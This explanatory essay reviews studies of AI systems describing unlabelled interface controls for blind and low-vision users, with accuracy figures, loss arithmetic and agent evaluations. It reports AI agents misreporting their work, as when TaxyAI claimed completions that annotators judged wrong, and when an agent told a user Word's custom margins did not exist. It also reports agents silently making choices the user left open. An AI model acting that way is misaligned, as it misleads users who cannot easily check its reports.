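Apple's study of Screen Recognition gives some evidence that imperfect descriptions help. Zhang and colleagues asked nine participants to rate, from 1 to 5, the usability of apps they found difficult. The average was 2.08 with ordinary VoiceOver and 3.73 with Screen Recognition. Participants said it was frustrating to know that a control existed but not what it was for.

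The comparison has several weaknesses. All nine participants knew which version they were using and tried ordinary VoiceOver first, and four of them worked for Apple as accessibility testers. Screen Recognition also revealed controls that VoiceOver had missed, so better names may explain only part of the improvement.

Two participants said they had to interpret some of the names, which they did by experimenting. A button called "down arrow", for example, might move an item down a list. That name is incomplete rather than false, so users can recover from it more easily than from "Archive" on a button that deletes.

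A wrong answer can still be of some use. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app in which GPT-4o described photos and answered questions about them. One man asked about the order of the buttons above his plane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him start to make sense of the panel, and he said such information "could be really life-changing". Another participant was less forgiving when the app gave the wrong location for a button on a car stereo.

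Some participants wanted the app to guess, as long as it made clear that it was guessing. One suggested the wording "based on what I see, this is probably...", and another wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" when the app refused to answer.

### Trust and undetected errors

Participants in this two-week study asked 549 questions that the photos could answer. GPT-4o gave false information in 22.2% of cases and declined to answer in 10.8%, yet participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Low ratings were rare and mostly came from people who had discovered an error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One participant stopped checking answers as his trust grew.

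That trust had some basis, since 91.8% of the app's initial descriptions contained no false details. The errors were concentrated in its answers to follow-up questions. These questions were mostly about physical objects, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so 22.2% isn't an estimate of how often current models get buttons wrong. But eight participants also used the app to describe their computer screens when their screen readers failed. In one photo, the app mistook a watch-battery charger for a dial that adjusts volume or light, which is much like inventing a purpose for an interface control.

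People may also explain away signs of an error. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) observed that blind people trusted automatic captions and, when a caption didn't fit its context, filled in details to reconcile the two. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed themselves for minor errors, for example by assuming they had pointed the camera badly. Someone who presses "Archive" and then can't find the draft might similarly assume they looked in the wrong folder.

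They were more careful when mistakes could be serious, such as when identifying medicine. *Say It My Way* (2026), which studied blind people's conversations with a visual assistant, also links trust and checking to what is at stake. But this strategy works only if users can tell that a mistake would be serious, and they get no warning of that from a delete button labelled "Save".

### Equal accuracy, unequal costs

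Suppose a model names 90% of unlabelled buttons correctly, and a user comes across a search button and a delete button. If the model misnames the search button, the user reaches an unexpected screen and spends 10 seconds going back. If it calls the delete button "Save", the user presses it and loses half an hour's work. The expected losses are

search button: 10% × 10 seconds = 1 second

delete button: 10% × 30 minutes = 3 minutes

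Suppose also that a sighted helper can identify either button in one minute. With these invented figures, the user's options compare as follows.

| What the user does | Search button | Delete button |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model's description | 1 second | 3 minutes |
| Hears "unlabelled button" and presses it | 10 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Hears "unlabelled button" and asks for help | 1 minute | 1 minute |

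For the search button, users do best to follow the description. For the delete button, a description that is wrong 10% of the time does more harm than no description if users would otherwise ask for help, but far less if they would otherwise press the button to find out what it does. Whether a sometimes incorrect description is worse than none depends partly on what users do when they hear nothing useful.

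In general, with *p* for the chance that the description is right, *L* for the loss if it is wrong and *C* for the cost of checking, following it without checking is better when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *C*, or *p* > 1 − *C* / *L*

Following a description of the delete button without checking it is worthwhile only if the description is at least 96.7% reliable. For the search button, checking is never worthwhile because it is more trouble than any mistake would be. This is the same abstention threshold as before, but the penalty now depends on what the user stands to lose. Overall accuracy counts mistakes about either button equally, so it can't show whether a system is safe to follow.

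A hedge helps if it persuades the user to check the delete button, which would reduce the expected loss from three minutes to one. If the same hedge precedes every guess, users may waste time checking search buttons too, or learn to ignore it. The opposite mistake also harms users, because someone who hears "Delete" on a harmless button loses no data but may never use that feature.

### Ten guesses in a row

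Most tasks involve several controls, which gives errors a chance to build up. If a task depends on ten guesses, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The model would need to be right about 99% of the time on each of the ten to have a 90% chance of making no errors.

The chance of success can be higher in real tasks. It rises to 73% if only three of the ten controls lack labels and the rest cause no errors, and to about 60% if all ten lack labels but the user notices and undoes half of the mistakes. Errors are also rarely independent, since a model that misreads an icon once will probably misread it again. When errors cluster in this way, more than 35% of tasks finish without any mistakes, but others have several.

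### Eight blind users and 1,258 commands

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied how well agents perform on blind people's own tasks. Eight screen reader users, aged 24 to 68, used an agent on their Windows computers for three weeks. The team built OLLA, a program that lets blind people give an agent commands and follow its progress by sound. At each step, OLLA sent GPT-5 a screenshot, the Windows accessibility tree, the user's command and the recent history. GPT-5 specified a control by name, type and position, and OLLA carried out the action.

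The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word, Excel, Zoom and Spotify. The team later repeated the commands with four other models. Annotators counted a command as partly completed if the agent finished at least one necessary step but not the whole task.

| Model | Completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
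| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The difference between GPT-5 and Claude is not statistically significant. GPT-5 also ran live on the participants' computers, while the other models started each task in a freshly opened application. Each model's margin of error is about three percentage points if the commands are independent, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because only eight people took part and many commands repeated the same task. Newer models would probably do better. The rates aren't comparable with the agent's 78.3% in A11y-CUA, which used a fixed set of 60 tasks.

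GPT-5 left 597 commands unfinished, counting both partial completions and failures. The most common problems were:

| Problem | Share of the 597 |
|---|---|
| The action had no basis in the current screen | 24.6% |
| The agent didn't find a control behind a menu or dialog | 21.4% |
| It followed a familiar procedure instead of the screen | 17.1% |
| It lost part of the request along the way | 14.9% |
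| It stopped too early, or carried on without making progress | 12.7% |
| It chose a common default instead of what the user asked for | 11.4% |
| It lost track of an earlier window, tab or other context | 10.2% |

One command could have several problems. The figures for losing part of the request and for stopping at the wrong time include only commands that were partly completed.

The first row includes invented control names, wrong control types and coordinates that missed the intended element. Kodandaram and colleagues don't count these errors separately. An agent that invents a control name hasn't necessarily hallucinated a control's purpose, since it may interpret the existing controls correctly and still try to use one that doesn't exist. The 147 cases make up 11.7% of all commands.

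The third row fits the idea that learned associations can outweigh what is on the screen. When asked to insert a comment in Word, GPT-5 took the usual route through the Review tab, although the option was under Home on that screen.

All five models received both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, and the team didn't compare labelled controls with unlabelled ones, so the study can't show how many failures missing labels caused. More than half of the commands were for Microsoft Office programs, whose controls are probably better labelled than those of many smaller apps.

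The study probably also missed some of the most serious errors. Some participants avoided tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents, and sometimes gave up on a type of task after repeated failures, so the success rates apply only to tasks they were willing to hand over. In interviews, participants wanted explanations and help when they were stuck, as well as automation. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important".

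Some errors deprive users of a feature rather than their data. In one case, an agent failed to find Word's custom margin settings and reported that they didn't exist. A user who believed this would have no reason to look further.

### Agents that stop and ask

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, built an agent that pauses when a user has a choice to make. They first ran a one-week field study in which four blind and low-vision people used an existing web agent, TaxyAI. TaxyAI reported finishing 484 of 576 feasible requests, but annotators judged only 189 of them correctly completed. In 113 cases the agent had failed at the task. In the other 182, it had made a choice that the request left open, without asking the user. For example, when one participant requested the cheapest sparkling water, it picked one of several at the same price.

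Peng and colleagues report that participants hadn't realised they had a choice in 95% of such cases. The interviews seem to have covered only about a dozen ambiguous tasks, so this figure is less precise than it looks. But it illustrates a problem that is easy to miss, because users can't object to a decision they don't know the agent has made.

At each step, Morae works roughly like this:

1. It first carries out actions that the request clearly requires, such as sorting products by price.
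2. GPT-4o writes and answers questions about whether several options fit the request or the user has left out important details.
3. If there is a real choice and Morae has enough information to explain it, the agent pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader.
4. If it needs more information, it explores further before pausing. If nothing is unclear, it continues.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried nine tasks on three websites with Morae, TaxyAI and OpenAI's Operator.

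| Average result | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Completion time | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was the slowest. Its sound cues and better access to the results may partly explain this. Operator showed its work as images streamed from a remote browser, which made the outcome hard to check with a screen reader.

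In a separate test on 256 tasks, Morae succeeded more often than Operator on tasks that required a pause (65.6% compared with 50.8%), but less often on tasks that didn't (44.8% compared with 55.5%). About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong moment, and it missed about 30% of the pauses it should have made.

Morae checks for uncertainty about what the user wants, not about what a control does. Suppose a user asks it to archive a draft and GPT-4o mistakes the bin button for an archive button. The request is clear and only one button seems to fit, so nothing would prompt Morae to pause. Requiring confirmation before risky actions has the same weakness. In the field study, the agent's instructions told it to ask before deleting anything, but an agent that had misidentified the button wouldn't apply that rule. Even if it asked "Archive this draft?", the user would say yes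 and the draft would be deleted.

One participant wanted Morae to report how confident it was, so that he could decide when to explore the page himself. Another wanted to choose how often it paused. Peng and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a threshold that depends on both the user and the risk, so that the agent would pause more readily at a payment screen than while scrolling.

Another option is to guide users instead of acting for them. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes AskEase, which looks at the screen and suggests keyboard steps to screen reader users. Participants found its guidance helpful, though it sometimes misinterpreted ambiguous questions. Because users carry out each step themselves, they can notice an unexpected result early, but by then pressing the wrong button may already have deleted something.

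### Showing where models disagree

A system can also give users evidence that a description is doubtful. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) had three models describe each image three times. They then asked 15 blind and low-vision people to identify unreliable claims in a single description, in a list of all nine, or in a combined version that showed where the descriptions agreed and disagreed.

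| Average per image | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims participants flagged | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged nearly five times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. The share of errors they caught may not have risen as much, because nine descriptions contain more claims, and probably more mistakes, than one. Participants also flagged some correct claims, such as a detail on a map that only some of the models had mentioned. These false alarms made up 11% of flagged claims with the combined version, compared with 21% with the single description.

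Participants in the study also relied on hedges to judge descriptions. When given a single description, they sometimes flagged a claim because its wording sounded uncertain. One woman trusted a description of a chart because it sounded factual and didn't use words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most errors. If a model hedges only some of its guesses, the others can therefore become more convincing.

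The 15 people differed in how they wanted to hear about disagreement between models. Five most liked hearing which models supported each claim, four preferred percentages, two preferred phrases such as "poorly supported", and four wanted no indication of support. A screen reader could announce "Archive or delete, models disagree" in a couple of seconds, whereas reading out nine descriptions of every button would be impractical.

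Chen and colleagues suggest using the same method for agents, such as one filling in an expenses form on a poorly labelled website. Several models would attempt the task, and the user would review the steps on which they disagreed before submitting the form. The team hasn't tested this on interface controls, where several models could share the same wrong association, just as one model can repeat it.
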